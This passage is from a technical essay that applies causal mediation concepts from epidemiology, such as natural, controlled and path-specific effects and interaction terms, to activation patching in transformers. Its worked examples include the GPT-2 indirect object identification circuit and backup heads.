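The mediator and the bypass each contribute 1 on their own, and the other 2 units appear only when both respond. Splitting the total between the two routes requires assigning those 2 units to one of them. Assigning them to the mediator gives TE = NIE + PDE = 3 + 1, and assigning them to the bypass gives TE = PIE + TDE = 1 + 3. The mediator therefore accounts for either 75% or 25% of the effect, depending on the convention.

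Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, argue that this is not a weakness of the definitions. Asking how much of an effect went through a mediator assumes that the effect consists of two separate parts, which is false when there is an interaction. If the model were Y = M + B, the interaction would be zero and both conventions would give 1 + 1. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, hold that the interaction can be informative in its own right, although statisticians often treat it as a nuisance.

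Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, gives a hypothetical example in which the choice of convention could change a policy. A training programme raises the share of students who pass an exam from 24% to 70%. It also raises the share who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40% to 75%. The pass rates for each combination are:

| | Little homework | More than three hours |
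|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 20% | 30% |
| With the programme | 40% | 80% |

If students on the programme did only as much homework as they would have done without it, the pass rate would fall from 70% to 56%, so the NIE is 14 percentage points, or 30% of the total effect. If students without the programme did as much homework as they would have done on it, the pass rate would rise only from 24% to 27.5%, so the PIE is 3.5 points, less than 8% of the total. Pearl describes the 14 points as the part of the effect owed to mediation and the 3.5 points as the part explained by mediation. The PIE is the relevant figure for a school that hopes to replace the programme with a cheaper way of encouraging homework.

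### Setting the mediator to a chosen value

A controlled effect is measured with the mediator set to a value the researcher chooses, and a natural effect with the mediator at the value it would have had under the other input. Pearl illustrates the difference with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The natural direct effect is zero for this patient, because without the drug the patient would take no aspirin, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect at two tablets a day is not zero, because it measures what the drug does when the patient takes two tablets whether or not they are on the drug.

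In the small model, CDE(m) = 1 + 2m, so the controlled direct effect depends on the choice of m. Setting the mediator to 0.5 gives an effect of 2, and setting it to 3 gives 7, which is more than the total effect.

Unlike natural effects, controlled effects do not generally add up to the total effect. CDE(0) and CDE(1) sum to the total of 4 in this model only by coincidence. Both measure the effect of the bypass, so adding them counts that route twice and leaves out the other. With Y = M + 2B + 2MB, for example, they are 2 and 4, which sum to 6, while the total effect is 5.

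Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not give an indirect effect either. Suppose M stays at 0 whichever input the network receives, so no effect passes through it. In the original model, the total effect is then 1 but CDE(1) is still 3, so the subtraction gives −2 even though the indirect effect is 0. There is no controlled indirect effect to use instead, because setting the mediator to a constant cannot switch off the bypass.

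VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out, does include a controlled effect, but only with the help of a correction called the reference interaction:

TE = CDE(m) + reference interaction + INT + PIE

At m = 0 this gives 1 + 0 + 2 + 1, and at m = 1 it gives 3 − 2 + 2 + 1. The reference interaction is the pure direct effect minus the controlled direct effect, so it cancels any change in the controlled effect that comes from the choice of m.

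For a single pair of prompts, a natural direct effect is a controlled direct effect at a particular value. The PDE equals CDE(m) with m set to M(a'), and the TDE equals CDE(m) with m set to M(a). The distinction matters in averages over many pairs, where a natural effect gives each pair its own value and a controlled effect gives them all the same one. Chetty and Imai's lecture slides, *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (2025), illustrate this with research on Taiwanese families. A younger brother may take resources away from an eldest daughter, but parents who have a boy also tend to stop at fewer children, which leaves more for each. One could estimate a controlled effect of having a brother by fixing the number of siblings at two for every family, or a natural effect by setting each family to the size it would have reached if the second child had been a boy.

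The same example shows why percentages of a total effect can mislead. In one analysis that Chetty and Imai present, having a brother lowers the daughter's chance of university admission by about 2.0 percentage points directly and raises it by about 2.2 points through family size. The total effect is 0.2 points, so the indirect effect is roughly 11 times the total. The individual figures are uncertain, since the direct effect is close to zero in another analysis of the same data. But such ratios can occur in any system where direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In a patching study, a component may score far above 100% because the rest of the model has the opposite effect.

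### Which effect each patch measures

Denoising measures the PIE, and noising measures the NIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this for transformers and conclude that the two procedures are not interchangeable estimates of one quantity. In the small model, denoising M recovers 1 of the 4 units (a score of 25%), whereas noising it removes 3 (75%). The total direct effect is the part that denoising fails to recover, and the pure direct effect is the part that remains after noising.

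Researchers also use ablation, which replaces a state without taking the new value from a particular source run. Zero ablation sets the state to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. The model may never produce either value normally. For example, if M is 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, its mean is 0.5, which no prompt produces. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that mean ablation therefore doesn't define a PIE or INT.

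An ablation measures Y(a) − Y(a,m), the effect of changing the mediator while the input stays the same. In the small model, mean ablation on the clean input lowers the output from 4 to 2.5. Nguyen and colleagues observe that this kind of comparison is not an indirect effect of the treatment, because the treatment would not have moved the mediator to that value. Zero ablation lowers the output by 3, which equals the NIE only because M(a') is zero here.

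A researcher can still use ablation to measure a controlled direct effect, by ablating the component in both runs and comparing the outputs. With M fixed at its average value of 0.5, the clean input gives 2.5 and the corrupted input gives 0.5, so CDE(0.5) is 2. This is the effect that changing the input would have if the component always had its average value.

The replacement can also come from a randomly chosen corrupted prompt instead of the one that matches the clean prompt. The model does produce this value, though not for this pair. This resembles what Nguyen and colleagues call an interventional effect, in which each person receives a mediator value drawn at random from people with similar characteristics.

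### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

The term "natural indirect effect" refers to two different quantities in these literatures. Pearl defined it in 2001 with the treatment withheld, as Y(a',M(a)) − Y(a'). Robins and Greenland had already described that quantity in 1992 as the pure indirect effect, and Y(a) − Y(a,M(a')) as the total indirect effect. VanderWeele kept "pure indirect effect" for Pearl's quantity and used "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele because noising is the more common procedure. Denoising therefore measures the natural indirect effect in Pearl's sense, and noising measures it in VanderWeele's.

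The two meanings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease jointly with it. Neither works without the other, so the outcome is Y = MB, where M is the activated protein and B is the drug. Both variables are 1 under treatment and 0 otherwise, which makes the total effect 1. In Pearl's terms, the direct and indirect effects are both zero. In VanderWeele's, the natural indirect effect is 1, equal to the total effect. Denoising the protein would score 0%, and noising it would score 100%.

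Pearl objects to the rival definition, which takes the indirect effect to be the total effect minus the direct effect. The two then always add up to the total, but the indirect effect contains no information of its own and describes a change in the wrong direction. In the small model, the pure direct effect of 1 comes from starting with the corrupted run and changing the bypass to its clean state, while the NIE of 3 comes from starting with the clean run and returning the mediator to its corrupted state. In Pearl's notation, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, or 1 − (−3) = 4. The arithmetic is the same under either convention, so it is safest to check which of the two formulas a study uses.

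### Applying the definitions to answer transfer

None of these effects distinguishes a component that computes a result from one that relays it. They depend on the values M(a) and M(a'), on any value m the researcher chooses, and on how the output responds to each combination of input and mediator, but not on how the model arrived at M(a). If we replaced everything upstream that feeds M with a lookup table that returns the same value for each input, and left the bypass alone, every effect in the table above would stay the same.

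A controlled comparison can ask a sharper question, if the researcher treats the answer itself as the variable to hold fixed. Let w and w' be two values of an intermediate result, such as a subtotal, and let r be the answer that the patched state holds. The controlled direct effect of the intermediate value is

Y(w,r) − Y(w',r)

If the state affects the output only by supplying the answer, the controlled effect is zero for every r, since the output depends on r alone. A natural effect, by contrast, lets the answer change along with the intermediate value, so a state that merely holds the answer can account for the entire total effect.

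Arithmetic prompts make it possible to hold the answer fixed by choosing the sources carefully:

- First source: (9 − 2) × 6 = 42
- Second source: (8 + 6) × 3 = 42
- Target: (1 + 4) × 2 = 10

The researcher patches the same site from each source into the target. If the target run uses only the answer from the patched state, the output is 42 both times. If it uses the subtotal, the outputs are 7 × 2 = 14 and 14 × 2 = 28. Answer transfer cannot produce different outputs here, because both sources have the same answer.

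The two sources also differ in their operands and signs, so a difference between the outputs shows only that the state supplied something other than the answer. Only the specific pair 14 and 28 would suggest a subtotal, and even that pair would not show which component computed it. If the output is 42 both times, the state might also contain the subtotal in a form that the later layers did not use.

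### Are natural effects worth estimating?

Epidemiologists have argued for decades about whether it makes sense to measure natural effects. Pearl says they describe how a cause operates under ordinary conditions, and argues that some practical decisions depend on them. Suppose a manufacturer can change its drug so that it no longer causes headaches, and wants to know whether the changed drug would still work. Patients would take as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug, which varies from person to person because people have headaches for other reasons. The relevant quantity is the pure direct effect. A controlled direct effect would describe a population in which everyone takes the same dose of aspirin.

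The manufacturer in this example disables the link between the drug and the headache without setting any variable to a value. Indirect effects can matter for similar reasons. If a law prevents employers from learning an applicant's sex, any remaining difference in hiring between men and women comes through other attributes, such as qualifications, and the indirect effect predicts its size. Pearl concludes that changing which signals reach a mechanism is more fundamental to causation than fixing the values of variables.

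Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014) disagree in *Mediation misgivings*. No person can be both exposed and unexposed at the same time, so estimating a natural effect from data on people requires assumptions that no experiment can test. Their main concern is that the estimate is useless for policy. Women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and so have more mammograms, which detect more breast cancers. A natural indirect effect would measure how many of the extra cases are due to the extra screening. A health authority can decide which women to screen, but it has no way to give each untreated woman the screening she would have had on hormone therapy. Naimi and colleagues therefore recommend controlled direct effects, which correspond to something an authority could do.

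They also have an answer to examples like the headache-free drug. They argue that explaining how to disable a link usually introduces a new variable on the path, such as whether the tablet contains the ingredient that causes headaches. The natural effect then becomes a controlled effect in a more detailed model. Pearl had anticipated this argument and thought it an unnatural way to model the problem. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, are closer to the critics. They hold that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if one can say how to carry out the intervention.

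As Naimi and colleagues acknowledge, there is no simple, general controlled indirect effect, so the critics' recommendation gives a scientist who wants to study the route through a mediator nothing to use in place of the natural indirect effect. Scientists also often need to understand a mechanism before any intervention exists. *Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?* describes a hypothetical search for a drug against a disease with a known genetic cause. A mediation analysis finds little effect through one protein, a later one finds a substantial effect through another, and the researchers design a drug for the second pathway and test it in a trial. The natural effects in this example never correspond to a treatment, but the researchers use them to decide where to look for one.

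Nguyen and colleagues treat the dispute as a matter of matching the effect to the question. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* finds that applied researchers get little guidance on how to do this. Natural effects suit someone who wants to explain an effect that has already occurred, while controlled effects, and interventional effects more generally, suit someone who wants to know what would happen after a change. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, a city has an injury-prevention programme that works partly by teaching parents to turn down their water heaters. The city then decides to set every heater to a safe temperature itself, and wants to know whether the programme would still prevent injuries. The effect it needs to estimate is the programme's controlled direct effect with the water temperature fixed at 120°F.

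This seems the best way to resolve the question for neural networks too. Patching computes natural effects directly, which mostly removes the practical objection to them, but the objection about usefulness still applies in some cases. An engineer who plans to disable an attention head permanently cannot supply a matching corrupted prompt for every user request. The head will have one fixed value, as the water heaters do, and the controlled direct effect at that value measures how strongly the input would still influence the output.

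For explanatory questions, Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the NIE and the pure direct effect, which corresponds to noising, to find out whether a mediator contributes anything in addition to the direct route. To find out whether anything besides the mediator contributes, they suggest the PIE and the total direct effect, which corresponds to denoising. They would report both decompositions if the aim is only to describe the effect.

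Their advice for detecting a mediated effect is risky in a network with backup heads, where noising can miss a component that denoising would find. After the two unpatched runs, measuring both effects takes one more forward pass than measuring one.

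## Components that depend on one another

The definitions above single out one mediator and put everything else into the bypass. In a transformer, most of the bypass consists of other components that researchers also want to score. One head may feed another, amplify its contribution, or replace it when it fails. Because of these interactions, scores measured one component at a time can add up to much more or much less than the total effect.

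### Three small circuits

Suppose a network has two components, each with the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. The output takes the same values, so the total effect is 1.

In a chain M1 → M2 → Y, component M1 feeds component M2, and M2 alone sets the output Y. Patching M1 changes the output by changing M2, and patching M2 changes the output directly. Each component receives 100% of the credit under both noising and denoising, because the whole effect passes through both components. The scores would be the same whether M1 computed the answer and M2 copied it, or M1 copied an operand and M2 computed the answer.

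The output can also be a product, Y = MB, as with the drug that works only together with the protein it activates. Each component amplifies the other's effect and can also switch it off, so the PIE is 0 and the NIE is 1.

The reverse happens when either component is enough on its own, as in Y = max(M,B). Denoising M alone fully restores the output, but noising M alone changes nothing because B is still 1.

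| Circuit | PIE of either component | NIE of either component | INT | Effect of noising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, M1 → M2 → Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = MB | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = max(M,B) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the last two cases as AND and OR gates. Their "Nobel Peace" circuit contains an AND gate, and a head with a backup forms an OR gate. They suggest that AND gates occur in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one. But the chain shows that serial dependence alone does not make an AND gate. The later head must also need something else from the clean run. Otherwise, denoising the earlier head would restore everything.

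The OR gate is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research systematically misses such causes. Most of its methods assume a counterfactual theory of causation, in which an effect would not have happened without its cause. Neither component in the OR gate counts as a cause under this theory, although the output depends entirely on the two of them.

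### Several mediators in epidemiology

Epidemiologists encounter the same double counting. Daniel (2016), in *Causal mediation analysis*, gives the traditional rule for linear models without interactions: the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. Suppose a treatment affects an outcome through two mediators, and the first mediator also affects the second. With invented coefficients, the paths might contribute:

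- 1 directly
- 2 × 1 = 2 through M1 alone
- 4 × 0.5 = 2 through M2 alone
- 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 through M1 and then M2

The total effect is 8. Analysed separately, each of the two mediators has an indirect effect of 5. The sum of these indirect effects, 10, exceeds the total effect because it counts the path through both mediators twice.

The usual remedy is to treat M1 and M2 as one joint mediator, which here has an indirect effect of 7. In a network, this means patching both components at once. An analyst who knows the order of the mediators can also start with M1, which accounts for 5, then add M2 and attribute the extra 2 to paths that go through M2 but not M1. Scores can also sum to more than 100% when neither component feeds the other, either because the components interact or because some other route pushes the output in the opposite direction.

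A more ambitious approach is to measure each path separately. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) defines a path-specific effect as the total effect in a modified system, where every link outside the chosen paths carries the value it would have had without the treatment. The paper's example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. In the example, everything except the headaches directly affects survival.

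A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if antibiotics contributed only what they would have without AZT. This is difficult to answer because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The direct path requires the pneumonia a patient would have on AZT, while the path through antibiotics requires the pneumonia the same patient would have off it. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who takes back earlier testimony. Formally, it is a variable that the treatment reaches by a chosen path and that then affects the outcome by both a chosen path and an excluded one. The same question about painkillers has no recanting witness, since headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

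Avin and colleagues proved that a recanting witness makes the path-specific effect impossible to determine in general, even from perfect data on every possible experiment. Their counterexample, applied to pneumonia, compares two populations. In one, a third of patients would get pneumonia only without AZT, and two thirds only with it. In the other, a third would always get it, a third only with AZT, and a third never. In any trial of either population, one third of untreated patients and two thirds of treated patients would get pneumonia. But the path-specific effect depends on how each patient's outcomes with and without AZT pair up, which cannot be observed in any trial. In linear models, the effect can still be determined.

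*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) finds that a recanting witness is also where Pearl's style of mediation analysis diverges from one based only on experiments that someone could carry out. This result matters much less for a network, because a researcher can record both values of every state and calculate the path-specific effect.

Dividing up the total effect remains a problem in a network. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) studies how heavy drinking affects blood pressure through body mass index and through GGT, a liver enzyme that body mass index may also affect. Two ordered mediators create four paths from drinking to blood pressure. The effect of each path can depend on whether each of the other three is in its treated or untreated state, so each has 2³ = 8 versions and there are 32 path-specific effects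 in all. Choosing one version for each path gives 4,096 possible sums, and 24 of them equal the total effect.

The 24 decompositions correspond to the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 orders in which one could switch the four paths from untreated to treated. Three ordered mediators would have eight paths and 40,320 such orders. Daniel and colleagues suggest averaging over the 24 decompositions or combining some of the paths, but they know of no intuitive meaning for the average when there is more than one mediator.

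### Path patching

Patching a head's output normally changes what every later component receives. Path patching limits the change to chosen paths. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022, and *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths from input to output. In the 2023 formulation, path patching gives exactly Pearl's path-specific effect for a deterministic system.

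The method copies shared parts of the network until each path has its own copy of the input. Their example has two layers, f0 and f1, each with a connection that carries its input around it:

G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path. Numbering the copies gives

G(x1, x2, x3, x4) = f1(f0(x1) + x2) + f0(x3) + x4

To test the path through f0 and then f1, a researcher sets x1 to the corrupted input and leaves the other three clean. Ordinary noising of f0 would corrupt x1 and x3 together.

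Splitting a model into finer paths does not remove the interactions between them. Let f0(x) = x and f1(u) = u², with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The output is (1 + 1)² + 1 + 1 = 6 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the four paths one at a time lowers the output by 3, 3, 1 and 1, a total of 8. Restoring them one at a time in the corrupted run raises it by 1 each, a total of 4. Neither total equals 6, because f1 squares the sum of the two paths that enter it.

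Path patching still helps determine how components connect. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast two arrangements that look identical when a researcher patches whole components. In the first, component A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and strengthens or cancels its signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

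Path patching can also show that an explanation is too simple. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan" with high probability. The textbook account of this behaviour, called induction, involves two attention heads in sequence. An early head marks the token "athan" as having followed "N", and a later one, the induction head, attends to the token with that mark and copies it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account in a two-layer transformer that had only attention heads. They kept the paths that the account requires and corrupted the other paths into the induction heads. On their scale, 0% means an explanation is as inaccurate as claiming that the induction heads do not matter, and 100% means it is perfect. The initial account scored 28.2%, and they then refined it.

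Searching paths also takes a lot of compute, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the depth of the network. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti et al., 2025) points out that many methods patch only the link between two components and let the change spread to everything after it, which mixes many paths together. Its method follows one complete path from input to output, and finds promising paths by working backwards from the output. In GPT-2 small it recovered 97.5% of the components in a well-studied circuit but only 47.6% of the connections. It performed poorly on a Qwen2.5 model, which has more layers, probably because the search covered too few of the paths.

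### Interaction in transformers

At the point where a head writes its output h, the residual stream contains

z = r + h

where r is the head's bypass: everything from earlier layers, plus the output of the layer's other heads. An earlier component that feeds the head also contributes to r, so noising the head makes the later layers receive that component's corrupted influence through the head and its clean influence around it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the architecture guarantees the structure behind a recanting witness for every mediator.

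The later layers then apply nonlinear functions to the sum, so the effect of changing h generally depends on r, and noising measures NIE = PIE + INT.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a limit on the size of INT. Let δM be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and clean inputs, and δB the change in its bypass. Let Ψ be the function that the rest of the network applies to the residual stream. Then

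|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × the maximum curvature of Ψ

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The curvature is the size of Ψ's matrix of second derivatives, and the maximum is over the region between the four runs. In the earlier model, Y = M + B + 2MB, both changes have length 1 and the curvature is 2, so the limit is 2, which equals the interaction.

The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass does not respond to the change in input. It is also zero if the later layers only add the two contributions, as they do when Ψ is linear. In six heads of GPT-2 small, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the researchers moved the head's state towards its corrupted value.

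This explains why noising and denoising agree in some studies and not in others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by average NIE and by average PIE, then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
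| Indirect object identification, with the names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Comparing years | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification, with new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object identification, with new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Comparing years | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the agreement task, the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The two versions of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small are especially informative because they use the same model and task and differ only in their corrupted prompts. Whether noising and denoising give similar results therefore depends partly on the prompts a researcher chooses. Vig and colleagues found that the two gave similar results for attention heads when they changed a single pronoun.

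A method can succeed on artificial test models without being tested on interactions between components, the main difficulty it would meet in a real model. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance and can test their methods against it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these models and found essentially no interaction between components in 99 of them. Tracr keeps each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so the components' effects add up.

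When a researcher patches several components together, the groups have interactions of their own. For two components A and B, the theorem that Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved becomes

effect of noising both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A,B)

The last term, the cross-interaction, is how much either component's effect changes when the other is already noised. Larger sets have one such term for every pair, every triple and so on. In the small circuits above, the cross-interaction is −1 for the chain and the AND gate, and +1 for the OR gate. The chain has a cross-interaction even though each of its components has zero INT, so individual scores are not enough to predict the effect of patching components together.

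### The indirect object identification circuit

Much of the evidence about interaction comes from one behaviour of GPT-2 small. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven groups, for this behaviour in 2022. This circuit is the closest thing researchers have to a known correct answer in a real language model.

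Three of the groups (duplicate token, previous token and induction heads) detect that "John" occurs twice and pass on where it occurs. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject of the sentence) use this to steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Backup name movers can do some of this copying when the name movers fail, and negative name movers push the output towards the wrong name.

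Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the wording of the clean one but used three different new names, so no name was repeated. The effects below are in units of logit difference, and the ranks are out of all 144 heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
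| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Denoising L9H9 has a larger effect than denoising any other head. Noising it has only about a ninth of that effect, because the rest of the model largely makes up for the loss. Denoising L9H6 has the second-largest effect, but noising it slightly improves the model's performance, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that this name mover was harmful.

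Denoising misses some heads that noising finds. L8H6 ranks first by noising but 133rd by denoising. The corrupted prompt contains neither John nor Mary, so information about which name to avoid cannot restore the answer "Mary". Of the nine heads that detect the repetition, denoising ranks only L5H5 in the top 26, while noising ranks all nine there.

These averages hide large variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE was larger than the absolute value of its mean. Even a precise average over 1,000 pairs can therefore describe any one pair poorly.

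### Backup heads and self-repair

In self-repair, other components compensate for one that has failed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier estimate that this compensation replaces about 70% of the lost contribution, and they conclude that the original component usually remains visible. The examples of L9H9 and L9H6 show that this is not a safe assumption.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by disabling all the name movers together and looking for heads whose effect then exceeded a threshold. They chose eight, but only four behaved like name movers. Those four rank between 4th and 12th by PIE and between 15th and 128th by NIE, and all have a negative INT, as a component in an OR gate would.

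A negative INT does not reliably identify a backup for the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by noising all three name movers and remeasuring the other heads. Three of the four heads that resemble name movers had almost the same effect as before, and most of the heads that did respond were not among those four. The effect of L10H2 rose from +0.05 to +0.31, although its INT was small, and L11H2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

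The effect of the negative name mover L10H7 changed more than any of these, rising by about 1.5, from −1.25 to +0.27, once the name movers were removed. A good part of the self-repair in this circuit therefore seems to come from a head that stops suppressing the right answer, rather than from a backup head taking over.

Positive values of INT are just as ambiguous. Both the induction heads and the negative name movers have them, but the two groups depend on the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways. When an S-inhibition head is noised, each induction head matters less because the information it supplies has lost a route to the output, while the negative name movers do less harm. Noising L8H6 halves the effect of both groups.

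The same kind of dependence explains why noising all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by only 3.68, while noising just the 26 heads of the circuit lowers it by 4.75. The model did better with all the heads noised in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

The explanation lies in the 118 heads outside the circuit. When the circuit is intact, noising these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. When the circuit is corrupted, noising them raises it by about 1.08, so they were pushing the output towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is the difference between these effects:

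−1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52

This matters for a common test of circuits called faithfulness, in which researchers disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check how much of the behaviour remains. The shortfall of 1.44 measures how much the outside heads contribute while the circuit works, but not the damage they do when it fails.

Overlapping functions also appear outside attention heads. In another task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Noising the second MLP, by replacing its output with its average over corrupted prompts, lowers the model's score by 0.374. Noising the third lowers it by 0.517, and noising both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The original study of this circuit described the early MLPs mainly as a chain, which would have made the joint effect smaller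 than the sum.

### Removing or reporting the interaction

A researcher could try to remove the interaction by ranking components by PIE, or by choosing clean and corrupted prompts so similar that INT almost disappears. Both methods miss the heads that detect the repeated name. With the two names swapped, none of the four induction heads reaches the top 26 even by noising, whereas with new names L5H5 ranks second. The prompts that produced the most disagreement between the rankings also revealed more of the circuit.

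Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting INT as a finding in its own right, much as Ikram and VanderWeele do in epidemiology. A large interaction indicates that a component's importance depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and that patching components one at a time may miss part of the circuit. They also accept that anyone who wants to describe what a component does independently of the others must control for interactions. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is manageable, but a complete account would require testing every possible set of heads, and there are about 2 × 10⁴³ of them.

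Reporting seems the better policy, but the values of INT for this circuit make sense largely because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. Even then, a negative INT was a poor indicator of which heads were backups. In an unmapped circuit, the sign of INT is better used to choose which heads to patch together than to infer what they do.

### Interaction and answer transfer

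Like the other effects, INT cannot distinguish a component that computes an answer from one that relays it. With (9 + 5) × 6 as the source and (8 + 5) × 6 as the target, INT is zero for the embedding of the first digit, which carries an operand, because nothing in the bypass differs between the prompts. INT is also zero for the final state at the last position, which carries the answer, because it has no bypass.

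The interaction is more informative when the prompts differ in several ways. A state that already holds the answer in a usable form should be able to change the output of a corrupted run by itself. So a component with a PIE near zero and a large positive INT probably supplies something that other clean states must complete. L5H5 and L8H6 fit this pattern. The inference is not certain, since other heads in the corrupted run might cancel an answer that the patch did carry.

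A large PIE is consistent with answer transfer but does not prove it. Patching L9H9, the best-known example in this circuit, probably does transfer the answer, because this head copies a name that is already in the prompt. Earlier heads identify which name is repeated, and most of them have a PIE close to zero. Ranking heads by denoising therefore puts the heads that deliver the name at the top and drops most of those that help select it.

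Finding the earlier steps can require a different measurement. Mueller uses a standard philosophical example to illustrate that causal dependence does not always pass along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a component can affect a later one that matters to the output, yet have no effect on the output itself. Dependence is guaranteed to carry through the chain only under special conditions, such as when everything passes through a single bottleneck.

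Mueller's remedy is to measure the effect on the later component instead of on the output. An earlier study examined how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. It found an important feature in layer 3 that responds to things in succession, but no earlier features that fed it. (A feature here is a direction in activation space that a separate network has learned to pick out.) Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the metric. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in layer 0, sequences of numbers in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2. The search also returned features of doubtful relevance, such as one for numbered citations, and a search that kept every local dependence would return far more of them.

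## What can and cannot be identified

A causal quantity is identifiable if the available data and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. To identify natural effects in studies of people, researchers usually rely on an assumption that no trial can guarantee. Researchers studying a network don't need that assumption, because they can rerun the network with any input. But rerunning it doesn't establish what a patched state represents.

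### The assumptions behind natural effects

The difficult quantity is Y(a,M(a')), such as the outcome for a patient on the drug who takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken off it. Pearl showed in 2001 how to calculate its average from ordinary data under four assumptions, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out. Among people with the same measured characteristics:

1. No hidden factor affects both the treatment and the outcome.
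2. No hidden factor affects both the mediator and the outcome.
3. No hidden factor affects both the treatment and the mediator.
4. Y(a,m) is statistically independent of M(a') for every value of m.

The average of Y(a,M(a')) is then

Σ E[Y | a, m] × P(m | a')

Here E[Y | a, m] is the average outcome among people with treatment a and mediator value m, P(m | a') is the share of people with treatment a' who have that mediator value, and the sum runs over all values of m. The formula combines average outcomes from the group with treatment a and mediator values from the group with treatment a'.

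Randomising the treatment removes any hidden factors behind it, and randomising the mediator too would do the same for the mediator. But Miles (2022) points out in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that researchers could then no longer see how the treatment changes the mediator, which is an essential part of the indirect effect.

The fourth assumption, cross-world independence, relates how a patient would respond on the drug to how much aspirin the same patient would take without it. We can't observe both, so we can't guarantee the assumption by experiment or refute it with data.

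In an invented example, every patient takes aspirin when on the drug, and half of them also take it when off the drug. Nobody recovers without the drug. On the drug, half the patients recover if they take aspirin, and none recover if they don't. The total effect of the drug is 50 percentage points. The share of that effect that passes through aspirin depends on which patients take aspirin even when off the drug.

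| Who takes aspirin even off the drug | Recovery on the drug with off-drug aspirin intake | NIE |
|---|---|---|
| The patients whom aspirin helps | 50% | 0 points |
| The patients whom aspirin does not help | 0% | 50 points |
| A random half of the patients | 25% | 25 points |

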